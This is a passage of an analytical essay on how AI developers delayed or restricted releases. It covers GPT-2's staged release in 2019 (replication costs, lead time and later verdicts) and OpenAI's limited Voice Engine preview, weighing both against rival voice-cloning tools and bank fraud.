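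Nvidia's behaviour fits this explanation. In August 2019 it announced Megatron, a GPT-2-like model with 8.3 billion parameters, and published the code for training such models across many GPUs, but not the model's weights. Someone at OpenAI told Shevlane that a hardware company gains when other people train large models on its machines, and has less reason to give away a finished one. Gokaslan thought that a high-school student with Megatron's code and enough money could train something like GPT-2. OpenAI was trying to slow copying while two much larger companies had a financial interest in making it easier.

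The published costs of these projects range from under $10,000 to $500,000, largely because they cover different things.

| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | Gokaslan's estimate for a single slow run of more than a month, with no experiments | Shevlane |
| $25,000 | One run of the largest Grover, without the cost of the data | Zellers and colleagues |
| $43,000 | Leahy's estimate of the value of the computing he used | Shevlane |
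| $50,000 | One run of OpenGPT-2 on fast cloud hardware | Gokaslan and colleagues |
| $500,000 | All the free computing that the Brown students used | Shevlane |

The two largest figures, $50,000 and $500,000, are consistent because Gokaslan and Cohen trained ten models at $50,000 each, changing the dataset or some other detail each time. The first model was the best, so the other nine were unnecessary in hindsight. The students' post originally gave the $500,000 figure, and a reader objected that hardly anyone had that much to spare. The students removed the figure because they thought it made copying GPT-2 look harder than it was.

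Gokaslan's estimate of under $10,000 is for someone who uses cheaper, slower hardware and gets everything right the first time. Leahy's experience suggests that a newcomer couldn't count on getting everything right in early 2019. That became much more likely after Grover's code came out in May. For most of the delay, a competent person trying to reproduce GPT-2 probably needed tens of thousands of dollars, which would exclude most amateurs without a sponsor but hardly any company or government.

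### The laboratories that waited

Several groups that could have published a large model followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face trained its own version of GPT-2 and announced in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair to OpenAI because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from GPT-2, and that they expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway. AI21, an Israeli company, believed people were exaggerating the danger of fake news, but it published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the matter. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for a paper on detection but didn't publish the model. Nvidia withheld Megatron's weights to avoid bad publicity, according to a senior member of OpenAI.

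These reasons came in large part from courtesy and concern for reputation, both of which would have weakened if the delay had lasted for years. They had little to do with a shared belief that GPT-2 was dangerous.

Shevlane argues that companies found it easier than universities to hold back. A company can review papers before publication and stop its employees from releasing a model. It also employs lawyers, press officers and sometimes policy specialists, whose job is to consider the risks and who can talk to their counterparts elsewhere. In March 2019, for instance, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI brought researchers and corporate managers together over dinner to discuss when to publish risky work. Universities have little power to stop a researcher from publishing, and careers there depend on papers. The field is also spread across many organisations, with nearly 500 contributing to just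 over 1,000 papers at one major conference in 2020.

The pattern has exceptions. Salesforce, a company, published its model, and the Grover team, based at a university and a non-profit, held back its largest generator for more than three months. But a delay of this kind fails as soon as one capable group declines to take part, and universities and independent students greatly increased the number of groups OpenAI had to persuade. The Brown students and Salesforce didn't discuss their plans with OpenAI's policy staff before publishing.

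### How much lead time OpenAI gained

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that it was "about 4 to 7 months" before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. He doesn't date either end of the range, but his chronology suggests that the lower end is late May, when Grover appeared. He puts that almost four months after GPT-2's announcement, though it was closer to three and a half. From then on, an attacker could have obtained the largest Grover model by posing as a researcher. The upper end fits September, when both CTRL and the largest Grover were open to everyone.

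Lead time, as defined earlier, ends when ordinary people can use an equivalent. Grover did not meet that condition in May, because the public could not download its largest generator and Zellers chose, however loosely, who received it. From that month, a website called Talk to Transformer let anyone generate text, but it ran only the smaller versions of GPT-2 that OpenAI had released. The first public match was OpenGPT-2 on 22 August, which makes the lead time 189 days, or just over six months, from the announcement on 14 February. OpenAI released its full model on 5 November, so for the last 75 days it was withholding something that people could get elsewhere.

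The end date is debatable because OpenGPT-2 was slightly worse than the original. Requiring a closer match would extend the lead time by only a few weeks, to the releases in September.

The start of the lead time is less certain. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane he remembered generating fake news stories with GPT-2 on his laptop in about December 2018 or January 2019, and being startled by how good they had become. If the model was ready for release by then, the lead time was a month or two longer than if counted from the announcement. Colleagues had warned him not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018, though the model was still improving then.

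### What a GPT-2-class model costs now

A hobbyist can now afford to train a model as good as GPT-2. Karpathy maintains nanochat, a compact open-source program for building a chatbot from scratch. In October, Willison (2025) reported in *nanochat* that 12 hours of training on a rented machine with eight Nvidia GPUs, at about $24 an hour, produced a model slightly better than GPT-2. That comes to about $290. By the end of January 2026, Karpathy had reduced the time to 3.04 hours and the cost to about $73, a six-hundredth of his estimate for OpenAI's original run. nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* lists a run of 2.76 hours on 5 February, which would cost about $66 at the same rate.

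"Better than GPT-2" here means a higher combined score on 22 standard tests. The score doesn't directly measure how well a model sustains a long, believable passage, the ability that worried OpenAI. The prices also cover only the final run, on code that others have already perfected, whereas at Brown in 2019 nine of the ten training runs were experiments that didn't improve the result.

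## How the GPT-2 delay has been judged since 2019

Most people who have judged the GPT-2 delay accept that it gave OpenAI some months before others copied the model. They disagree about whether those months were worth having and what the drawbacks were.

### The charge that the delay was futile

Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that the staged release hadn't been particularly useful, because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate. The Brown students had just published OpenGPT-2 to make much the same point.

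Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director during the delay and had co-founded Anthropic by 2024, later came to a broader version of this view. In his newsletter (*Import AI 375*), he compared a public estimate of $50,000 for training GPT-2 in 2019 with about $250 in 2024. He concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls more than a hundredfold in five years. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 price at around $20.

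Falling prices are a good reason not to keep a model scarce forever, but they matter much less over nine months. Clark's figures imply that the price fell two-hundredfold in five years. At a steady rate, it would have dropped by a little more than half between February and November 2019. Someone who couldn't afford $50,000 in February probably couldn't afford $25,000 in November.

People who weighed the decision at the time also expected copies. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, predicted in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that replication would take at least a couple of months. He thought this "breathing room" was worth having. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, expected a version online within a few months but still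 opposed release. Shevlane's later estimate of four to seven months is longer than Howard's minimum. Shevlane and Dafoe add that a delay of a few months can still hinder the many potential wrongdoers who lack a state's resources.

Clark also suspects that the delay backfired. He thinks fewer groups would have built such models if OpenAI had published GPT-2 immediately, because fewer people would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. That fits what Leahy and the Brown students said about their motives. But immediate release would have given everyone the full model on 14 February, and extra copies of a public model add little danger. Clark's suspicion therefore counts against the delay only if OpenAI's secrecy led someone to build a model more dangerous than GPT-2. Grover and CTRL are the candidates because they were easier to steer, but it is unclear from the reasons their makers gave whether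 either would have been built anyway.

### The charge that it was publicity

Howard reported that most academics who worked on language had reacted badly, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had kept it secret to generate media hype. The Next Web joked that the threat from AI had reached the level of the Cuban Missile Crisis because a laboratory had changed the size of a text generator. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, one of the organisations behind Grover, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

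The weaker part of the criticism is that GPT-2 was nothing special. Howard accepted that it contained no great advance in method, but argued that the hard part of a technology is often showing that something can be done at all. Zelikman pointed to LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, on which GPT-2 improved the best perplexity from 99 to 8.6, compared with roughly 1 to 2 for people. A gain of that size deserved attention even if it came mostly from more data and computing power.

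The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before researchers could. Headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. As evidence, OpenAI gave the public a bullet-point list of risks, but outside researchers couldn't test whether those risks were real without the model.

Clark has since conceded much of this. He wrote that OpenAI had warned that people might use GPT-2 to impersonate others online, but had run no experiment to support the warning. He thought the study comparing synthetic news with real news had helped, and that the other claims needed similar work.

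So OpenAI claimed more than it had shown. That doesn't mean it did so for publicity, and it could have enjoyed the attention while believing its own warning. Publicity alone doesn't easily explain the dull work that followed, such as negotiating contracts with universities and measuring detectors' errors.

### The charge that it hurt defenders more than attackers

Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. His reason, he told MIT Technology Review, was that strong generators make the best detectors, which the Grover team also argued.

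Howard had foreseen this problem. He estimated that a copy would cost about $100,000, including trial and error. That would exclude small organisations, but he thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign power, which could easily afford it. The only practical defence he saw was for many people to use the same tools to spot and counter disinformation. He ended up undecided, because release would bring misuse sooner but withholding would leave fewer defences and less understanding.

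Much of this argument draws on an analogy with computer security. Researchers who find a vulnerability commonly tell the software's maker privately and wait for a fix before publishing. Aaron Gokaslan, the other Brown student, pointed out to Shevlane and Dafoe that the wait is often only about a month. OpenAI's delay looked excessive by that standard. Howard used the same analogy to support some delay, since publishing a dangerous tool without warning would resemble a "zero-day" attack, which defenders have had no time to prepare for.

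According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by saying that language models weren't dangerous. When his own team published a language model, CTRL, he said that such models did carry dangers, and used the comparison with information security to argue that researchers therefore needed access to them.

Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison with software vulnerabilities may fail for AI. Machine-written text, like a cloned voice, can deceive people because of a social habit. They assume that a fluent comment came from a person, and no software update can change that. Warning the public is a poor substitute, because constant suspicion is tiring and can lead people to distrust true information.

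Even in security, the case for publishing a flaw depends on whether a fix exists. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete fix was to replace the whole system of locks. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but publishing such flaws was normal in his field.

Detection might serve as a kind of patch, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that attackers can use a detector to improve their fakes. When the Grover team removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of the new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe add that a detector that works in a laboratory may cost too much to run or flag too many innocent people.

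Shevlane and Dafoe also ask who would have had the knowledge without publication. Attackers can often find a software flaw for themselves, so they learn little when it is published. Fewer outsiders could make an original discovery in AI, but many of the defenders are companies such as Facebook that employ many AI researchers and could probably make such a discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

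This last point applies less to GPT-2, because OpenAI had already published the main ideas. Withholding the weights mainly kept the model from people with little money, including petty spammers and university researchers.

Their argument also leaves open how long a delay should last, because a software delay ends when the patch is ready and GPT-2 had no patch to wait for. EFF agreed that the comparison was "broken", since no vendor could fix the problem, but inferred that no finite period of secrecy would reduce the risk. It expected powerful institutions to rebuild the model while the public stayed ignorant of it. Zelikman had a similar doubt but reached the opposite conclusion, preferring that OpenAI not release the model at all. He would have supported a delay of some months if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem in that time.

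Nobody has measured how much the delay slowed either side, so Cohen's claim that defenders lost more is a plausible guess. The sample texts that OpenAI published made up for some of the defenders' loss, but only OpenAI's few partners could fine-tune the full model on propaganda or product reviews and test whether detectors still worked.

### The defence that it was a rehearsal

Clark justified the delay in 2019 by saying that the field needed practice before it built anything more dangerous, and others found this persuasive. Peter Eckersley, research director at the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI is a member, called the staged release "a useful experiment" that had shown how many details a publication decision must get right. Huyen thought it might set a precedent even though it had done little for GPT-2 itself. Zelikman called GPT-2 a "good toy example" and wanted researchers to develop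 their expectations on a case where mistakes would do little harm.

EFF feared that if a respected laboratory could withhold a model on its own judgement, others might do the same and claim safety as the reason. Private laboratories already had commercial reasons to keep their data and code secret, and the custom of open publication was one of the few pressures on them to share. EFF wanted independent researchers to agree on a process before laboratories withheld models.

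OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, but The Decoder observes that this approach didn't catch on. Developers chose instead to test a model, add safeguards and then release it.

The people involved in the GPT-2 delay no longer agree about what it was practice for. In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributed the decision to an outdated belief that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems with "outsized caution". By 2025 OpenAI expected gradual progress and preferred "iterative deployment", which means releasing each system and learning from how people use it.

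Miles Brundage, who had helped OpenAI decide how to release GPT-2 and had since left the company, disputed this history. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying the launch was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. Brundage was defending his own past work, and OpenAI was defending its present policy. His account fits the months from May 2019 onwards well, but it fits February less well, because OpenAI had not yet announced any steps.

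Anthropic's 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview offers slight evidence that the GPT-2 delay was a useful rehearsal. Some of the people involved in the GPT-2 decision helped lead the announcement, and The Decoder contrasts the concrete findings Anthropic published with OpenAI's lack of them in 2019. That difference may reflect a lesson learned, but a software flaw is also much easier to demonstrate than a threat to public debate.

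### Clark's verdict, and whether the harm came

Clark's retrospective is the most detailed judgement by anyone who took part in the decision. He thinks OpenAI was right about the direction and wrong about the timing and scale. He wrote that every misuse on its 2019 list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later. As of 2024, he also thought the effects had been smaller than OpenAI had feared. In his view, the most disruptive use of language models had probably been churning out low-grade content for money, which wasn't on OpenAI's list.

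He traces the mistake to a failure of imagination. OpenAI's staff had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, but few organisations, even among intelligence agencies, have as much skill and money as OpenAI. Misuse spread once products such as ChatGPT let people use the technology without any skill. He sees a similar pattern in fake images, where abuse rose after simple websites and programs appeared.

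OpenAI's experience with later models supports the point about imperfect foresight. After two years of offering GPT-3 and other models through its API, OpenAI reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most.

There is very little recorded harm from GPT-2 itself. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019, and The Decoder wrote in 2026 that the feared harms never happened. Some misuse could have gone unnoticed, as Weiss's comments on the Idaho Medicaid plan nearly did, but there is no sign of misuse on the scale OpenAI had described.

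GPT-2's own record helps show whether that model was dangerous in the hands of the people who could get it in 2019. The later misuse shows that machine-written deception was a real danger, but not that withholding GPT-2 did any good, because the people responsible used stronger models that companies were selling. If a government ran a successful influence campaign with a modern chatbot in 2025 or 2026, that would confirm OpenAI's forecast but reveal almost nothing about whether the nine-month delay was worth it.

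Clark concludes that if experts can foresee a danger but not its date or severity, they should be slow to build policy on it. He has become wary of proposals to license AI developers or restrict open models, partly because governments seldom give back powers once they have them. The only 2019 recommendation he still backs with confidence is that governments should monitor AI's abilities and effects. His account carries some weight because he was admitting his own mistake, but by then he worked for a company that licensing would have affected.

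His argument is stronger against permanent rules than against what OpenAI did. If nobody can time a danger, any early precaution will probably look premature, and what matters is how much of a burden it imposes. A law may last for decades, but OpenAI could end its delay whenever it liked, and did so within nine months. The burden fell on researchers and hobbyists. Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher, said he was sad to think about the applications that these hobbyists, the "tinkerers", would not build.

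### Two errors of hindsight

Knowing what happened after the GPT-2 delay makes the decision hard to judge fairly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, showed this problem with medical cases. In their first experiment, 20 students rated decisions in 15 cases on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a heart condition had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate.

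The students read one version in which the operation succeeded and another, placed well apart from it, in which the man died. The physician had the same information in both. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. The true effect may be larger, since many students remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. In other experiments in the series, outcomes influenced even people who said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings.

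The result has held up, though it came from only twenty students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The gap in ratings between success and failure was large, at about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. It was 0.64 even among people who said the outcome shouldn't count.

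The same bias can affect verdicts on the GPT-2 delay. The delay looks silly now because the model turned out to be fairly harmless, but if someone had used a copy to disrupt an election that autumn, the same decision, made on the same information, would look far-sighted.

A short delay was reasonable given what OpenAI knew in February 2019. The model had surprised OpenAI's own staff, and the company admitted that it wasn't sure of the danger. It could publish the weights later, but it couldn't recall them once they were published. Its failures were also visible at the time. It offered little evidence, gave no timetable, and never said what finding would change its mind.

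Baron and Hershey say that outcomes can fairly count in judging a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has reason to mislead. Outcomes can also improve estimates for the next similar decision. Outsiders in 2019 knew much less about GPT-2 than OpenAI did, so the lack of visible harm is some evidence that the company overrated the danger. It is also a reason to ask for better evidence next time, as Clark now does.

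The second error is to treat the absence of harm as proof about the warning. Suppose a developer warns of a danger, holds back its model, and nothing bad happens. A sceptic concludes that the warning was false, and a supporter concludes that the precaution worked. We would expect no harm in either case, so its absence can't show who is right. It is evidence only against a third possibility, that the danger was real and the precaution failed.

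What happens after the precaution ends can help separate the two. For GPT-2, it ended in practice when OpenGPT-2 appeared in August 2019. If the delay alone had been preventing a wave of abuse, one should have followed, but none is on record. The Decoder suggests that the harms failed to appear partly because alternatives were already available. However, more public copies gave attackers more opportunities.

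Clark's explanation is that GPT-2 was too weak and too awkward to use for most of the people who might have abused it. If so, the warning was premature and the delay prevented little harm. The warning could instead have had lasting effects by putting websites on guard and prompting work on detectors, but this is less likely, since the detectors of late 2019 couldn't stop a careful forger.

### False alarm or precedent in 2026

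When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, commentators immediately brought up the GPT-2 delay. Scientific American called that delay the last time a major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public. The Decoder cited it both as a warning at which the industry had "rolled its eyes" and as a precedent showing that laboratories don't have to release everything they build. It also quoted the programmer Simon Willison, who thought calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz but expected the caution was warranted this time.

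About two months later, Marcus used GPT-2 to argue that Anthropic was repeating an old trick. He observed that the world hadn't ended, that Anthropic's valuation had risen after the warning, and that the company was now selling a model it had called too dangerous, with some guardrails added. The rise in valuation is a reason for suspicion. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of a trick, because the model was restricted during those two months and a successful restriction would also have prevented harm.

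There is no good evidence that the GPT-2 delay made people less willing to believe later warnings. Marcus is only one critic, and no survey or experiment has tested whether reminding people of 2019 changes how they respond to an AI warning. The sceptical experts in Scientific American gave reasons other than GPT-2 for their doubts. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology said that many of his colleagues saw Mythos Preview as more of the same, and that security firms and officers have an incentive to stress the worst case. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, noted that the model had faced very weak defences in tests.

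Banks and regulators took the warning seriously despite the apparent false alarm over GPT-2. Within about ten days, German banks were consulting the authorities about the risks, and the Bank of England said that testing of AI risks had intensified. They might have responded even faster without the memory of GPT-2.

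## Voice Engine: a voice-cloning tool kept in limited preview

When OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a tool that copies a person's voice, on 29 March 2024, several start-ups were already selling voice cloning, as Fortune (2024) noted the same day. GPT-2, by contrast, had no public equivalent when OpenAI announced it.

Voice Engine uses a single 15-second recording of someone speaking to read any supplied text aloud in a close imitation of that person. According to OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), the company first developed the tool in late 2022 and began private tests with partners in late 2023. OpenAI chose "to preview but not widely release" the tool, citing the risk of imitation in an election year.

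The Japan Times (2024) reported that about ten developers had access to the preview, although OpenAI had planned to admit as many as 100 through an application process. A spokesperson said the company scaled back the preview after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers. OpenAI had already set prices and a launch date of 7 March, according to TechCrunch reporting summarised in BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025).

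The partners agreed to get the speaker's explicit and informed consent, to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and not to let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI monitored use and added a watermark, a signal in the audio that lets it trace a recording to the tool. OpenAI also said that before a broad release, any company should have a way to check that speakers are knowingly adding their voices and a "no-go voice list" to block imitations of prominent people.

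### The public was already using the same model

OpenAI explained the method in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (June 2024). It trained the model on recordings paired with transcripts, so the model learned which sounds a speaker would probably make for a given text. To copy a new voice, the model takes the 15-second sample and its transcript. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until what remains resembles that speaker reading a new text. OpenAI doesn't have to retrain the model for each speaker.

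OpenAI's preset voices come from the same process as cloned ones. Voice Engine began powering ChatGPT's spoken replies in September 2023. That November, OpenAI began selling developers a text-to-speech API with six preset voices, each made from a 15-second recording of a professional actor. Willison (2024), who had built a tool on that API, was surprised to learn that the voices were made from so little audio.

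So OpenAI withheld much less than it had with GPT-2. Anyone could pay to have the model read any text in the voice of an actor who had agreed to it, but customers couldn't supply a recording of somebody else. OpenAI could keep earning money from the model while blocking the use that worried it most, which probably made the restriction easy to sustain. It applied the same rule to GPT-4o, a later model that handles sound directly, by limiting its speech to preset voices.

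### Was there any lead time to gain?

In February 2023, more than a year before the announcement, the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his voice to break into his own Lloyds Bank account. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* reports that he uploaded five minutes of recorded speech to ElevenLabs, a start-up whose service he used for free. After some adjustments, the clone passed the bank's telephone check, and Cox could see his balances and a list of recent transactions.

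A public match therefore existed by February 2023 at the latest. OpenAI had no lead, whether counted from the announcement or from the planned launch three weeks earlier. The most generous count starts in late 2022, when OpenAI had a prototype, and gives a lead of only a few months. It is unclear whether that prototype was good enough to sell.

Five minutes of speech is much more than 15 seconds, and the difference matters to a fraudster because far more people have left a few seconds of clear speech online than several minutes. In November 2023 the German start-up Coqui published XTTS-v2, an open-weight model that it advertised as needing a six-second clip. If only a short-sample tool counts as a match, the lead time grows to about a year from the prototype, but still ends before most people had heard of Voice Engine.

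Nobody outside the preview could check whether these rivals sounded as good as Voice Engine. OpenAI published some sample recordings but no test scores, so "match" here means a tool could produce a usable clone.

Downloadable voice cloning has since become routine. Resemble AI published its Chatterbox model in May 2025, and *Clone Your Voice* (Devs) shows programmers how to clone their own voices with it on a laptop, using thirty seconds of audio. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS in January 2026. In *Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS*, Ronacher (2026) used it to find a narrator for a game he was building with his children. He took 28 seconds of his own voice from a conference talk on YouTube, where anyone could have found it. The cloning version of the model needs only a few seconds of audio. Its documentation describes no way to make a cloned voice whisper or sound sad, which matters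 more for a game than for a short fraudulent phone call.

| Available | System | Recording used or required | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| By February 2023 | ElevenLabs | 5 minutes in Cox's test | Hosted service, free version |
| November 2023 | XTTS-v2 | About 6 seconds | Download, non-commercial licence |
| May 2025 | Chatterbox | 30 seconds in Devs's guide | Download, free |
| December 2025 | OpenAI's Custom Voices | Up to 60 seconds | Hosted service, approved customers |
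| January 2026 | Qwen3-TTS | A few seconds | Download, free |
| September 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.8 speech models | 30 seconds | Hosted service, consent check |

Users no longer need much technical skill either. Botmonster Tech's *Voicebox clones your voice and gives it to Claude Code* (2026) reviews a free desktop app that offers seven speech engines and runs on the user's machine, where no company can monitor its use. Google's service, by contrast, clones a voice only after a consent check, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*.

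### Voicebox and VibeVoice

Meta announced a similar speech model called Voicebox (unrelated to the desktop app) in June 2023 and said it could imitate a speaker from two seconds of audio. The company published the research paper but withheld the model and code, citing possible misuse.

ElevenLabs was already open to the public, so Meta had no lead time to gain against hosted services. XTTS-v2, a downloadable cloning model, followed five months later. In October 2024, academic researchers in China released the weights of F5-TTS, which builds on the method in Meta's paper. Meta had withheld its finished model but published a good part of what capable groups needed to build another, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-2.

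In August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, an open-weight model that can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. Within about two weeks it took the code down, saying that people had used the model in ways Microsoft hadn't intended. Others had already made copies, which the licence allowed, and they put them back online, so the removal probably stopped only people who didn't know about the copies.

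OpenAI never faced that problem because it kept Voice Engine on its own servers. But it could control only its own tool, and by 2024 there were many others.

### Did banks listen?

The preview could not gain any lead time, so the best remaining argument for it was that it served as a warning. OpenAI urged banks to phase out voice authentication, which uses a customer's voice as a password. It also asked for policies to protect people's voices, public education about deceptive AI content, and better ways to trace where a recording came from.

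Regulators and politicians had started work on the problem before OpenAI's public appeal. By July 2023, a group of US senators had asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to protect people from fraud with cloned voices, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2023). In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. OpenAI says it had shown the technology privately to senior policymakers from the summer of 2023. Those meetings may have had some influence, but OpenAI's account doesn't name the officials or describe anything they did as a result.

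Banks also had earlier and more specific warnings. In August 2023, The Trusted Professional, an accountants' newspaper, relayed a report that Pindrop, which monitors calls for many of the largest US banks, had seen a jump in voice fraud attempts that year. A customer of Nuance, which sells voice authentication, had suffered a deepfake attack in late 2022, around the time OpenAI was building its prototype.

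Lloyds defended voice ID after Cox's break-in, telling reporters that it was optional and safer than security questions, and that the bank had other layers of protection (IT Brew, 2023). The comparison has some force, since criminals can buy or guess the answers to security questions, but of the two, only voices became easier to fake in 2023. TD Bank, Chase and Wells Fargo used similar voice ID systems.

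Eight months after OpenAI's March 2024 appeal, the BBC journalist Shari Vahl used a clone of her own voice to get past the voice checks of two major banks, according to NCFA Canada's *Can Cloned Voices Crack Bank Security?* (2024). In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that he was terrified that some institutions still accepted a voiceprint to move large sums. "AI has fully defeated that," he said, according to Fortune (2025). His complaint is good evidence that OpenAI's appeal had not ended the practice.

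Altman was not neutral on this. Biometric Update pointed out that he was selling AI while promoting the idea that nobody would be able to tell people from machines. He co-founded World, a company that scans people's irises to prove they are human. The BBC's result still supports his point about voiceprints.

Banks were still adapting in late 2026. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) describes banks looking for new ways to establish trust, and American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that they were adding checks on top of voice and video. Jakimenko argues in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks* (2026) that the European Union's AI Act lacks the identity verification rules banks need.

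There is no sign that any bank or regulator made these changes because of OpenAI. Fraud attempts, journalists' break-ins and the spread of cloning tools are enough to explain them. The preview may have raised public awareness, since newspapers covered it widely, but nobody measured what people knew before and after it.

### Misuse through other companies' tools

In January 2024, just before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote. The man who made the recording told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs' software and that it took less than 20 minutes. The calls came two months before OpenAI announced Voice Engine, and they showed that the danger was real and that people could already misuse voice cloning with other tools.

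For that reason, a commentator for GZERO Media doubted that OpenAI needed a limited trial to understand the risks. She cited the Biden calls and criminals who imitate a child in trouble to get money from the parents. Her examples are convincing evidence that the danger exists, but a trial could still teach OpenAI which consent rules partners would actually follow. OpenAI has published little about what it learned.

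Other companies' safeguards were often weak. ElevenLabs added identity checks for its more powerful tools after Cox had made his clone. In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, published a test of six voice-cloning products. Four let its researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio with no real check that the speaker had agreed. Generally, the user only had to tick a box. A fraudster whom OpenAI turned away could therefore use a rival's product by making a false declaration.

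Losses to voice cloning are hard to measure. The US Federal Trade Commission counted $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostor scams in 2024, but that total covers every kind of impersonation, including emails and human callers. American Banker cites a Deloitte estimate of $12.3 billion in 2023 and a projection of $40 billion by 2027, but neither figure isolates voice cloning. Individual cases are often unclear too. McConvey (2026), in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, reports that criminals used AI impersonation to take €95 million from the bank Fideuram, but it isn't certain that they used a cloned voice.

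These figures do not measure how much fraud OpenAI prevented by holding Voice Engine back. The effect on determined criminals was probably small, because they had cheap substitutes throughout. The effect on casual misuse may have been larger. BGR's writer, Chris Smith, worried less about professional fraudsters than about an "average Joe" who clones a friend's voice as a joke. Someone like that might never look for a specialist tool but would try a button in ChatGPT. Smith also thought that OpenAI's planned prices would have made abuse very cheap.

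### What the partners did, and who had to look elsewhere

OpenAI named five partners in its announcement. Age of Learning, an education company, used Voice Engine to record teaching material and to speak personalised replies to pupils. HeyGen, which makes video avatars, used it to translate speech into other languages while keeping the speaker's voice and original accent. Dimagi builds tools for community health workers and used it to give them feedback in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya.

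The other two worked with people who have difficulty speaking. Livox, which makes a communication app for people with disabilities, used Voice Engine to offer them voices that sounded less robotic and stayed the same across languages. Doctors at Lifespan, a health system in Rhode Island, restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. Their sample came from a video she had recorded for a school project.

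Her case shows why a short sample matters. Apple had offered a feature called Personal Voice since September 2023, but users had to read set phrases aloud for about 15 minutes. Someone diagnosed early can do that, but a person who has already lost their speech may have only a few seconds of clear audio on an old phone.

Patients in that position outside Lifespan's pilot could not use Voice Engine. OpenAI took no public applications, and its partners couldn't let individual users create their own voices, so a Livox customer with an old recording couldn't upload it. Patients who could find and trust other tools could still clone a voice, though without the hospital staff who supported the pilot. ElevenLabs could work from existing recordings, and a relative with some technical skill could run XTTS-v2 at home.

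### Verdicts in 2025 and the tool's status in late 2026

A year after the announcement, Smith wrote that holding Voice Engine back "was and still is the better move". He accepted that cloning scams had happened without OpenAI's tool, but argued that releasing it could have made them even easier. He hoped the company would wait until the public could recognise cloned audio or developers could label it reliably. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it was still testing the tool with trusted partners and learning from their work in speech therapy, language learning, customer support and video games.

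Smith's view is defensible as a judgement about one company's conduct, since a firm can reasonably decline to add to a problem it can't stop. It is weaker as a claim about public safety, because the delay didn't stop any other supplier.

By then OpenAI seemed to be moving on from the original model. In March 2025 it released new speech models with preset voices only. In The Decoder's view, GPT-4o's audio abilities had replaced Voice Engine. According to Neowin, OpenAI said at the time that it was exploring ways for developers to supply their own voices, in line with its safety standards.

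OpenAI's *Changelog* records that voice cloning returned as "Custom voices" on 15 December 2025, more than 20 months after the preview, for "eligible customers". A week later, Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, described this as broader access and explained that OpenAI kept the restriction for safety. Customers have to apply through OpenAI's sales team.

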